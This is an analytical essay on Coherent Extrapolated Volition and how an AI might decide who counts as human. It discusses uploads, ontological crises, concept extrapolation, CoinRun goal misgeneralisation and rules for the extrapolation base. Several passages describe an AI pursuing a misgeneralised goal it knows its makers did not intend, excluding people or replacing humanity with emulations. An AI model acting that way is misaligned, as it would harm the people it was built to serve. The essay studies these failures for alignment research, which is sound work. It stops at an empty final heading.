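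In his later work, Cederborg argues that any AI of this kind must give each person meaningful influence over which wishes about that person it adopts, though he considers this far from sufficient. He argues that no version of CEV for humanity as a whole can provide this influence, because billions of other people would dominate the decision. He thinks removing fanatics or religion from the population would not address the main problem. He uses the name Alignment Target Analysis for the study of what would go wrong if an AI successfully pursued the goal its designers chose, and says that no research project is devoted to it. He says the parliament had been part of Arbital's description of CEV since 2016, so the flaw went unnoticed for about seven years.

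Idealised selves could choose to give each person this influence, so his claim about every version of CEV may seem too strong. But each person's protection would then depend on the majority's goodwill, because the 80% could refuse to grant that influence.

Cederborg's rule would stop a majority from expelling someone out of dislike. It offers less protection from a majority that means well, because a wish that shows concern for someone's well-being counts whether or not that person approves. People who sincerely believed that the 20% would be happier if they were more selfish could still have the AI make the 20% more selfish.

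The rule is also unclear about general definitions. The idealised selves in the ten-person example wanted to protect minds that direct their own lives. They named nobody and may not have been thinking of the six people who later became passive. If their wish counts as a wish about those six, the six could have blocked it. Otherwise, the AI can exclude the six without acting on a wish about them. Cederborg acknowledges that it will often be hard to tell whether a proposal gives people the influence he has in mind.

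## What does "human" refer to once minds and bodies can be changed?

Even if every idealised self wanted to keep all living people, the AI would still have to recognise them as human. It could leave someone out, even with no majority hostile to them, because its concept of a human wrongly excludes a case its makers never met.

Suppose Ruth is alive when the AI starts, and later develops a disease that gradually destroys her brain. Surgeons replace each failing part with a computer component that does the same job. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a similar procedure in *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time while the patient stays awake. The patient can press a button to try out each simulation before the surgeon removes the tissue. By the end, the mind runs on a computer and the body dies.

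At each stage, the AI has to decide whether Ruth, one of its beneficiaries, is still there. It could stop protecting her while she is still alive, or it could keep counting her after she is gone and look after a program that benefits nobody. In the second case, it may already have let surgeons remove a brain that it should have saved.

### Features that used to come together

Nearly everyone we have called human has had a human body and human parents, remembered a human life and made decisions. We seldom have to ask which of these features makes someone human because they usually occur together, but Ruth's treatment separates them.

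| What has happened to Ruth | Human body | Human parents | Remembers a human life | Makes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An implant does the work of one damaged region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implants do all the work of her brain | Yes, apart from the brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her body dies and her mind runs in a data centre | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| She deletes old memories to save computing power | No | Unclear | In part | Yes |
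| The program only answers questions in her style | No | Unclear | In part | No |

If we treat each of the four features as either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. Suppose the AI learns that something with all four is human and something with none, such as a chair, is not. That leaves 14 combinations unlabeled, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules agree about people and chairs. Most of these rules are silly, but 166 remain even if we require that gaining a feature never makes something stop counting as human.

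Two familiar cases narrow the number of rules further, to 70. A newborn has a human body and human parents but remembers no life and makes no real decisions, and we call it human. A dog makes decisions but has none of the other three features, and we don't call it human. If we say that the program in the data centre has no human parents, 34 of the 70 rules count Ruth as human. If we say that it does have human parents, because Ruth had them, 64 count her as human.

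These numbers aren't probabilities, since an AI would be more likely to learn some rules than others, but they show why more examples of ordinary people wouldn't help much. Patients with amnesia or in a coma help separate memory and decisions from the other features, but they all still have bodies and human parents, so the AI can learn almost nothing from them about a mind without a body. The second calculation also shows that it can be unclear whether a feature applies. Ruth had parents, but nobody gave birth to the program, and whether it counts as having "human parents" affects the result more than all the examples of newborns and dogs.

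Isaac Asimov's robot stories illustrate both of the AI's possible mistakes, though as fiction they are no evidence of how real machines would behave. His robots may not harm human beings and must obey them, so their behaviour depends on whom they take to be human. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company teaches two robots to decide whose orders deserve obedience by judging mind, character and knowledge rather than appearance. The robots conclude that they are the best examples of human beings and should take priority over the others. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have disappeared, leaving behind robots that recognise someone as human only by a Solarian accent. The robots attack visitors from other worlds, but a woman who grew up on Solaria can command them by speaking in her old accent.

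A rule that defines humans by mind and character would still count Ruth as human in the data centre, but it might rank a cleverer program above her. A rule based on accent works on Solaria as long as only Solarians live there, but it would exclude Ruth as soon as her new hardware gave her a different voice.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

An AI's model of the world can change even if Ruth doesn't. The AI might start with a model that contains people and later adopt a more accurate one that contains only particles and fields. If its goal is to protect people, that goal is now about things its model no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. The paper's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain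 temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

De Blanc wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, and he proposed a method for the translation. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The goal is a function U that gives every state in O₀ a score. The agent looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ back to O₀, and it scores the new state by the old state it corresponds to:

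U₁(state) = U(φ(state)).

The map φ from new states to old ones may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to several old ones with different probabilities. To choose φ, the agent also builds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones and checks how closely each model can reproduce the other. T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the effects of an action *x* in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the agent's sensor readings in each state. A good pair of maps makes φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ close to T₁ˣ and A₀φ close to A₁, and meets the same conditions with the two models swapped. The agent should be able to translate a situation into the old model, predict an action's effect there, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives.

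De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. The best one matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares, at 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end kept its score of 1, and every other square scored 0, as most people would expect.

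The result is neat because the agent wanted to be somewhere that its sensors could identify. If it had wanted the second square from the left, De Blanc's map would give the second square of the longer corridor a score of 1 and the middle square 0.503. The agent already knows exactly where the middle square is and what happens there, so no further fact would turn 0.503 into a yes or no.

Ruth's case is more like the middle square than the end of the corridor. The AI's old model might contain just two states, "Ruth is here" and "Ruth is gone", while the new one contains thousands of partly replaced brains. A map of this kind could give one of these brains a score of 0.5. The score might mean that half of Ruth is there or that there is a 50% chance that all of her is, and the right action depends on which it means. An AI that thought half of Ruth had survived might give her half as much protection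 as anyone else.

The map also preserves whatever helps the AI predict events, which may not be what we care about. If the program in the data centre answers every message as Ruth would have, it behaves almost exactly like the state "Ruth is here", and the AI will match the two whether or not anyone is conscious inside the computer. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, limits it to models with a finite number of states, and says it would take too much computation for large ones. He hopes others will find better methods, and suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

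### Splintering, and a game about a coin

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when conditions change so much that old concepts and definitions stop being valid. The concept of honour has already splintered. It once covered reputation, integrity, chastity and a right to take precedence. If Homer had told an AI to increase honour, the AI would now have to choose among them.

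His remedy is concept extrapolation. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a collection on LessWrong, defines it as the skill of taking a concept from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. The collection's example of an extreme case is the definition of "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. (This is extrapolation of a concept, whereas CEV extrapolates a person's wishes.)

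An AI can fail to learn that a feature matters if all its training examples share it, even if that feature is the most important one. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and then replaces everyone with cheerful humanoid robots. Everyone in its training examples was equally human, so being human never helped it give the right answer. A CEV programmer would face the same problem. Everyone alive at the start has a body, so the programmer couldn't tell from the data whether having one matters.

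An AI could run into such cases by chance, but Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) that an AI pursuing a goal hard will deliberately search unusual cases for easier ways to achieve it, and that these are the cases where the goal diverges from its intended meaning. If a stripped-down Ruth counts as a whole beneficiary and needs a tenth of the computing power, an AI trying to serve as many beneficiaries as possible has a reason to strip her down. An AI running CEV would have less reason to, since it isn't maximising a count, but the idealised selves may ask it to use resources sparingly.

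#### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments in a much simpler setting give some evidence that machines can extend a concept correctly. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not. A standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward.

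*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an ordinary agent trained on 100,000 such levels and then tested on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, barely better than the 55.5% managed by a crude program that kept moving right. The agent would run past the coin and jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

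They then gave their own algorithm images from 50 of the new levels, with no information about reward. It compared these with the training levels and produced two hypotheses about the goal, roughly "go right" and "get the coin". A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin hypothesis. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. A "prudent" version that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without the person's choice, collected it in 65.4%.

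This is a real improvement, and it came from noticing that the training data had two possible meanings. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the game is very simple. The algorithm is proprietary to a company that Armstrong helped found, so outsiders can't easily check how far the method extends.

The prudent version suggests that an AI unsure whether what mattered was Ruth's body or her mind could sensibly try to keep both, leaving her brain alive as long as possible while it ran the program. Her disease will eventually make that impossible, and the AI will have to choose between them.

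#### Who supplies the answer?

In CoinRun, a person could settle the matter with one choice because everybody knew the game was about the coin, but nobody can choose between two pictures of Ruth as confidently. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that in many new cases no way of extending a concept is objectively correct, although we still care which one an AI adopts. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar argument about personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he held that we could know everything about a case like Ruth's and still find no further fact about whether she had survived.

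In AXRP's *18* (2022), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Armstrong says that Newton's concepts did not have many possible extensions when relativity arrived. An AI that knew what "mass" meant in 1900 would have had only a few candidate meanings to consider. "Human" seems harder to extend, since it could refer to the body, the brain, the memories or several mixtures of these, and no experiment can eliminate any of them.

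The AI could ask Ruth, but before the operation her answer will depend on how the AI describes it. "You will wake up in a data centre, free of the disease" and "we will destroy your brain and start a program that resembles you" could both accurately describe the same procedure. Armstrong makes this point about human feedback in general. We need an AI to tell us the key details and leave out the rest, but deciding which details are key requires judgement, and it gets harder as situations become less familiar. After the operation, the program will say that it is Ruth whether or not she survived, because the surgeons copied the part of her that answers such questions, and Moravec's button has the same weakness.

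### Does humanity survive if only copies remain?

Ruth's case extends to the whole species. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long survey of research that might prevent AI from causing human extinction, raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital emulations of people kept running. It cites Moravec's account of people replacing themselves with emulations, and the economist Robin Hanson's picture of an economy in which emulations, modified and selected for useful work, do most of the jobs. Critch and Krueger deliberately leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present-day safety research, though they allow that it could become important.

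Setting aside whether emulations are human is reasonable for research on keeping today's systems under control, but Critch and Krueger's definitions depend on the answer. "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" calls an AI "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and nobody could stop it, and "misaligned" if its deployment would create conditions in which the human species can't survive. A prepotent AI might move everyone onto computers as emulations and then let the atmosphere become unbreathable. If emulations are human, the species has survived and the AI may not be misaligned. Otherwise, the AI has caused the extinction that Critch and Krueger want to prevent.

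They also mention an in-between possibility, in which humanity dies out although it could have prevented this at every point. Gradual uploading could lead to this if each person freely chose it, for reasons as good as Ruth's, until the last biological human died. Nobody might be able to say whether this was a mistake or, if it was, when it happened.

The answer matters most to people who stay as they are. Suppose that Ruth's brother Tom refuses to be uploaded. He needs oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, and Critch and Krueger stress that few of the Earth's possible future states would provide all of these. Computers can run in places where Tom would die within minutes. An AI whose goal was the survival of humanity could count eight billion emulations as humanity and conclude that it didn't need to preserve the air Tom breathes. CEV would handle this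 better if it kept track of particular people, because Tom would be one of them. But if it relied on a statistical estimate of what humanity wants, as Yudkowsky suggests it might, nothing would direct it to consider Tom individually.

Armstrong's *Value generalisation theory of change* lists awkward cases besides emulations, including imperfect uploads, hive minds, mixtures of humans and language models, and human-like minds created with inhuman preferences. He thinks nobody could write down a definition of "human" that holds across all possible futures. But he thinks an instruction such as "prevent human suffering" still has meaning, because we know what it means in ordinary situations and have some idea of how to extend it.

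### Wouldn't a superintelligence know what we meant?

One objection is that a machine intelligent enough to upload Ruth would be unlikely to be confused about whether she was human. It would have read everything people have written about uploading, and it could predict better than Ruth's family how they would describe her.

This is probably right about what an AI would know. But Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI may understand that we didn't mean what it is doing and do it anyway, because its goal is the one its programmers wrote, not the one they had in mind. Armstrong similarly argues in *Value generalisation 2* (2026) that we don't benefit from an AI working out the values we would have wanted if it follows different ones. In Ruth's case, the AI could accurately predict that people would want her protected, yet still have a goal, fitted to earlier examples,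 of protecting things with human bodies. The prediction wouldn't affect what the AI protects unless its builders had connected it to the goal.

He also explains why greater intelligence won't fix this on its own. An AI can test its model of the world against observations, and it may drop the concept "human" if modelling atoms predicts events better. It can't test its goals this way, so something has to preserve the role that "human" plays in those goals after the concept stops being useful for prediction.

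CEV's defenders have a better answer than most, because how people would want the word "human" applied to Ruth is itself one of the wishes CEV is designed to act on. If the programmers got that right, the AI would not keep following a rule about bodies after learning that nobody wanted it to. It would work out how the idealised selves of the people alive at the start would answer the question. Those people are easy to identify because the usual human features still occur together in them.

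But the programmers would have to make that connection before the AI was intelligent enough to correct them, and they would have to use concepts such as "person" and "wish", which can also split into several meanings. The word "human" may also have no settled meaning for the AI to discover. We weren't thinking of someone like Ruth when we said that the AI should serve humans, so the idealised selves would be making a new decision about her. They might decide to exclude her, as a majority could in any vote on membership.

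### What current models do with the word

Bostrom was writing before large language models, which already understand most ordinary instructions though they are far from omniscient. Developers may therefore be able to build a system's goals out of understanding it already has, and to do so earlier than he expected. It is hard to measure how much these systems understand.

Plato is supposed to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have answered by producing a plucked chicken. Armstrong based an informal test of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, on this story. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener seizes a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another replies that he fits the definition. Claude's answer agreed with the second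 listener. It noted the similarity to Plato and Diogenes and said a plucked bird would have made a better objection, but didn't mention that the "fellow" might be a plucked bird.

Armstrong takes this as a sign that models reason well about a description but don't notice when it is wrong. One answer to one prompt is weak evidence for that, and the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" nearly always means a person. Armstrong admits the prompt was misleading but says that was the point, because people will write descriptions to deceive future AIs. A commenter objected that anyone watching Diogenes would see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words, so the test may show a lack of information rather than poor judgement. Armstrong replied that giving the model a good description of the scene would solve this case but not the general problem, because systems that describe scenes also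 fail in unfamiliar situations.

Claude's mistake was also the less dangerous one for Ruth. Claude counted a chicken as human because it was reluctant to exclude anyone for being small or slow. It argued that we are surer such a person is human than we are of any definition, so a definition that excludes him must be wrong. An AI that reasoned this way about the original population would be slow to stop counting any of them as human.

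In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to infer how much the models valued each outcome. By this measure, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. But a model that has to pick one of two outcomes will produce a ranking even if it has no real preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models seem to express can change considerably with the format of the question, so the inferred values may depend a good deal on how the researchers asked.

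Even if the rankings are real, they concern a different failure. A model that values one country's people below another's is unfair to them, but it still includes them in the comparison. If an AI decided that Ruth had stopped being human when her body died, it would give her no weight. A test that compared only groups the AI already recognised as people would not reveal this.

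## Which definitions would keep the original people included?

A programmer who didn't trust an AI to work out who is human could give it a rule instead. The rule would have to be definite enough to apply to cases nobody had foreseen. At least five kinds are available:

- Fixed roster: the AI lists every human alive when it starts. Those individuals count from then on, and no later definition can remove any of them.
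- Species membership: a being counts if it is a living member of the species *Homo sapiens* when the AI checks.
- Mental capacities: a being counts if, when the AI checks, it can form a plan, give a reason for it, and change the plan if the reason turns out to be wrong.
- Continuity or descent: everyone alive at the start counts. So does any being whose body or mind continues that of someone who counts, and any child or copy of someone who counts.
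- Sentience: a being counts if there is a non-negligible chance that it can have good or bad experiences.

Adrià Moret proposes the sentience test in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He requires only a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient, because we can't be certain which beings have feelings and he thinks some risk of harming one is worse than no risk.

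Only the roster always refers to the original people as individuals. Definitions based on species, capacities or sentience describe a kind of being, so any being of that kind can satisfy them. An AI that had to serve members of *Homo sapiens* could let everyone now alive die of old age, raise eight billion others from frozen embryos, and still have as many humans to serve as before. The descent rule begins with particular people, but their descendants can satisfy it after the original people are gone.

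### Seven cases

In the table below, the passive adult, the infant and the person with advanced dementia were all alive at the start. So were the later child's parents and the person whose mind became the upload in an operation that destroyed the brain.

| Case | Fixed roster | Species | Capacities | Continuity or descent | Sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult made passive by comfort | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
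| Infant | Counts | Counts | Not yet | Counts | Counts |
| Person with advanced dementia | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Upload | Unclear | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A thousand copies of one upload | One place at most | None count | All 1,000 count | All 1,000 count | All 1,000 count |
| Child born later | Doesn't count | Counts | Once old enough | Counts | Counts |
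| Chimpanzee | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

The capacities rule, the kind the idealised selves chose in the ten-person example, is the worst for the original population. It keeps only one of the four people who were alive at the start, the one who no longer has a body. A programmer could make the test easier, but a test that someone with advanced dementia could pass would probably also include the chimpanzee, since chimpanzees make tools and remember their companions.

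Another repair is to count capacities that a being once had or will normally develop. This would include the passive adult, the person with dementia and the infant again, but still leave out someone born with a severe intellectual disability. A superintelligence could also change what counts as normal development. Moret argues that an AI able to model what humans would want after mental upgrades could probably model what squirrels would want after them too. If it actually gave chimpanzees such upgrades, passing the test might become normal for chimpanzees.

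Defining the original people by species keeps the passive adult included, because comfort doesn't change anyone's species. The definition is weakest for uploads such as Ruth, the patient whose surgeons replaced her failing brain with computer parts. When her body dies, the species rule excludes the program that remains, which is right if she dies too, but if she survives, the rule excludes a living member of the original population.

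Continuity requires a standard for when someone is still the same individual, and Moret describes two. Under the somatic standard, people are living organisms and survive as long as their metabolism keeps working. Under the psychological standard, they survive as long as their mental lives are continuous. The upload fails the somatic standard but may meet the psychological one. It is included in the table either way, because the rule also covers copies.

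Moret also lists conditions, taken from Nick Bostrom, under which a radical enhancement would preserve the person. The change is gradual and adds abilities without removing any. The person keeps old memories, many basic desires and many relationships, and freely chooses each step. These conditions are meant to be sufficient. If an AI treated them as necessary, the passive adult would fail for having lost abilities, and the person with dementia would fail nearly all of them. A continuity rule meant to keep the original people included needs much looser conditions.

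A definition based on descent, by contrast, can include too much. People build AI systems and train them on human writing, so a loose reading of "child" could cover the AI itself. Moravec called his book about such machines *Mind Children*. An AI that counted its own successors as humanity's descendants could conclude that humanity was still flourishing after the last human had died.

The roster includes the passive adult, the infant and the person with dementia because it lists people by identity, regardless of ability. But its cutoff is arbitrary. About 250 babies are born every minute, so starting the AI one minute earlier would exclude about 250 people. Everyone on the roster will also die eventually unless the AI prevents it, and then nobody would be left to serve. The roster therefore works only as a minimum, and another rule is needed for adding people to it.

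### How copies multiply votes

If each copy of an upload counts separately, anyone who can be copied can gain votes. A thousand copies of one upload could outvote a town of 999 other people. An upload that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber all the people now alive by day 33, when there would be 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, copies.

A billion copies of one mind would also have more influence than a billion different people. CEV gives weight to wishes that are strong, clear and widely shared, and copies would agree about everything when they first start running, because they would share every memory and wish.

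Moret considers how an AI that must satisfy all the beings it expects to exist after it acts could itself create an enormous number of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those, and disregard everybody else. He avoids this by having the AI act at any moment on the wishes of the beings that exist then. New minds count only once they exist, so the existing beings decide which ones to create. Their idealised selves would understand the procedure, and Moret expects them not to let the wishes of new minds outweigh their own.

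His rule takes away the AI's motive for flooding the vote. It still lets the original people give their majority away by stages. Suppose that in each round the voters approve enough newcomers to increase the total by half. After *n* rounds, the original people's share of the vote is

(2/3)ⁿ.

The original people have 67% of the votes after one round, 44% after two and under 2% after ten. They could have stopped this decline in either of the first two rounds, and their idealised selves would foresee it. But they might be generous enough to accept it, or might trust the newcomers more than they should.

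The programmers could instead make an upload and all its copies share one vote. This removes any reward for copying and is fair on the first day. But after fifty years of separate lives, a thousand copies may differ as much as sisters do, and each would still have only a thousandth of a vote. A roster that can admit new people handles this a little better. Ruth keeps a single place however many programs claim it, and her copies can apply for their own places once they have become different people. Someone would still have to decide what happens to Ruth's own vote if her copies disagree about how to use it.

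### Having a say and having protection

A roster could list the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, or the people the AI must not harm. Being on the first kind of roster protects a person much less than being on the second, because one vote among eight billion almost never changes the result. Democracies, for example, have often sent voters to die in wars they had voted against.

CEV doesn't require people to be alive for their wishes to count. Suppose the idealised selves decide that people who do nothing all day are using up land that others could enjoy. The AI makes a complete recording of the passive adult's mind, then kills him painlessly in his sleep. In every later round, it extrapolates his wishes from the recording. He stays on the roster, and his vote counts as much as anyone else's. Ruling this out would mean requiring everyone on the roster to be alive, which is already a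 form of protection.

In the familiar reverse case, a group is protected but has no say in decisions. Small children can't vote, but the law forbids killing them, and many countries ban cruelty to animals, which can't vote either.

The programmers could use a different rule for each list, counting only the original people's wishes but forbidding the AI to harm any sentient being. A chimpanzee would then have protection without a vote, and a thousand copies would each be protected but add no influence. This would suit the original population better than any single rule in the table. But a list of protected beings is useless until somebody specifies what the AI may not do to them. A ban on harm would clearly forbid killing the passive adult, but it is hard to say whether it would forbid giving him another ten years of comfort.

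### Why begin with living humans?

Before the AI has consulted anyone, somebody has to choose whose wishes it extrapolates. Moret calls this the standing problem and argues that the programmers can't leave the choice to the AI.

The Arbital article gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the first extrapolation base. If people would decide after reflection that mammals deserve a vote, their extrapolated wishes can grant it later, whereas including mammals now could make a mistake permanent. Someone can also care about an animal's welfare without being committed to acting on its extrapolated wishes, which might be very strange. Finally, people disagree about how much animals matter, and the programmers have no particular reason to side with those who care most. Those people can use some of their own influence to protect animals.

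The first two reasons would equally justify consulting only the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' idealised selves could give everyone else a vote later if that was right, and other people's extrapolated wishes might include something horrible. So only the third reason can count against consulting contributors alone. Unlike non-human mammals, people outside the project can withdraw their support or fight for control of the AI if the builders ignore them.

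Arbital rejects two larger groups on similar grounds. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe may have wishes as alien as those of a parasitic wasp, and they aren't here to protest. The dead are a harder case because their wishes would be recognisably human, and some of them, like the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the field. But the living can decide to include the physicist Leo Szilard if they think it fair, and if they don't, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". The dead also outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so giving them equal votes would make the original population a small minority from the first round.

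Arbital's article includes living people who have no bargaining power, such as young children and uncontacted tribes. It also counts people frozen by cryonics companies, if anyone could revive them. Its case for including people therefore can't rest on bargaining power alone. Its other reasons are that ignoring the powerless would be unkind, that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple.

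But a chimpanzee alive today is also powerless, and may well be present in that future. Only the arguments about relatives and a simple boundary clearly separate it from an uncontacted tribe. Moret argues that if it is unfair to leave out humans who can't object, it is also unfair to leave out animals who can't. He adds that simplicity doesn't make a proposal morally better, since extrapolating only one person would be simpler still.

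#### Is equal weight the obvious settlement?

Arbital calls "the people who are still alive" a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The article compares CEV to a dispute between two physicists over the mass of an electron. One thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants to program an AI with the other's figure, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither of them, but they can agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people who expect their extrapolated wishes to differ might agree on a procedure before they know what it will produce.

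A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that giving every living person equal weight stands out enough from the alternatives to settle whom to include. The comment imagines five people who each have an argument for a different rule. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes the AI can plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to depend on present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to include every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations.

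The commenter also thinks that giving everyone equal weight may not prevent conflict. If the aim is cooperation, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. The dictator could share all resources equally or change nothing, but people could justifiably object to either. Vast new wealth would satisfy those who just want pleasant lives, but many people also have competing wishes about what the rest of the world should be like.

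This is a serious objection to the physicists' comparison, because Carol knows exactly what she will lose if everyone gets equal weight, while neither physicist knows in advance that a fair experiment will favour the other. A reply on the page refers the commenter to sections added to the article afterwards. Those sections explain whom to include, but not why each person should get equal weight.

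Alice's proposal is still the safest of the five for the original population. Bob, Dennis and Evelyn would all give most of the votes to beings who are not living humans. Carol's proposal keeps every living person in the base, but someone with no money or position would have almost no influence.

### Moret's sentientist version

Moret would replace CEV with "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition". The AI would do what all sentient beings, including future ones, would agree they want if they had much longer to think under better conditions.

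Moret compares extrapolating only human wishes to a company extrapolating only the wishes of its chief executive, or only those of men. The executive's idealised self might turn out to care about everyone equally, but nobody else would want to depend on that. Animals and digital minds depend on humans in the same way under CEV, and Moret thinks they have more reason to worry, because people already make animals suffer in factory farms for a small pleasure. An AI that served only human wishes might spread wild animals to other planets or run vast numbers of simulated minds, and many of these beings might suffer. If their wishes counted from the moment they came into existence, their wish not to suffer would be so strong and so common that the AI would almost certainly stop.

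He uses this argument to answer the worry that predators might vote for violence. The prey would also be in the base and would object.

The argument is persuasive about suffering, but most of the ways CEV might abandon the original people need not involve any. A contented man who has stopped making decisions isn't in pain, and under Moret's proposal he would still have his vote. But he wouldn't have a large bloc of other beings with a strong interest in his independence, and his share of the vote would be tiny. A common estimate puts the number of insects at about ten quintillion (10¹⁹). If insects have a non-negligible chance of sentience, and the AI gives each one a millionth of a person's weight, they still have about 1,250 votes for every human vote. Moret's definition doesn't say how much weight each being should have, although the outcome for the original people depends almost entirely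 on it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, objects that if H₀ is humanity today and extrapolation produces H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, acting on the values of H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀ would mean replacing H₀ with it. Moret replies that the AI upgrades only its models of people, and the people themselves can go on living as they are. He also thinks it implausible that better-informed models would want to kill everyone and create new beings, and says that nobody seriously defends this.

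His first reply is correct about the extrapolation itself. The second is too hasty, because philosophers have long debated whether some forms of utilitarianism would approve of replacing people with happier ones. It also covers only killing, and an AI could replace the original people much more gently by giving them every comfort while ensuring they have no children.

Moret is cautious about putting his proposal into practice. An AI that valued digital minds might create them in huge numbers and then fail to recognise their suffering. Trying to force the proposal on people who strongly preferred ordinary CEV might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He concludes that it is unclear which version would be best to attempt.

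### Is a ban on removing people a Bill of Rights?

The programmers could write a roster into the first version of CEV and forbid every later version to remove anyone from it. If Bₙ is the extrapolation base in round *n*, the rule is

B₁ ⊆ Bₙ for every *n*,

apart from people who have died. In words, the base may grow but may not lose any living person who was in it at the start.

Yudkowsky would probably refuse, since he refuses to give the first version a Bill of Rights. People who believe in an inalienable right think it holds regardless of what anyone else thinks. But the AI can learn about the right only from those people, because it isn't recorded anywhere else. If most extrapolated people don't share the belief, a programmer who writes it in anyway is imposing their own belief on humanity, which Yudkowsky regards as taking over the world.

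He also distrusts his own judgement, and says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Each added rule is a guess about what people will want and makes the system more complicated, and rules are harder to remove than to add. He expects humanity to adopt a Bill of Rights once the process is running, perhaps one that binds every later system forever, but he thinks humanity should make that decision, not him.

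A ban on removal avoids some of this because it is a single short rule. If we treat Yudkowsky's "three in ten" as an error rate, one rule has a 70% chance of being right, while ten independent rules have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of all being right. His figure is rhetorical, but his objection still seems much weaker against one rule than against ten.

Wrongly keeping someone on the roster would usually do little harm, too, because it would add only one unwanted vote among billions. If the AI isn't sure whether a program is still Ruth, it can therefore keep her on the roster. The harm could be much greater under a procedure that let a few fanatics extract concessions from everyone else, so the ban's safety depends on the method of combining votes.

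The ban on removing people is hard to lift, as Yudkowsky fears, but removals are also hard to reverse. The programmers can't avoid permitting some irreversible step, and removing a voter who should have stayed does more damage than keeping one the majority would rather remove.

#### The terrorists' advice

Yudkowsky has a test for what programmers may write into the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence, sincerely fear making a mistake, and ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an is pointless, because he wouldn't. They need advice that he could accept and would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would settle on extrapolating the whole world, because they can't persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes AI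 researchers who similarly hold that if they do the job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it.

Most entries in a Bill of Rights would fail this test. The terrorists and the American, for example, wouldn't agree on whether to protect blasphemy or require its punishment. A ban on removing people is much more likely to pass. Each side has reason to fear that the other's followers will one day be the majority, so each would want the other to promise that nobody now alive will lose their place. The argument for extrapolating everyone in the first round also supports keeping them in the second.

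The programmers choose who counts as humanity whether or not they impose the ban. Yudkowsky could reply that the idealised selves will adopt the ban themselves if they want to keep everyone, and that if they don't, the programmers are overruling them. But the programmers have already overruled anyone who wanted a smaller humanity in the first round, and he admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Without the ban, 80% of people can decide that "humanity" means the 80%, so programmers who leave it out favour whichever group turns out to be larger.

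#### Ways around it

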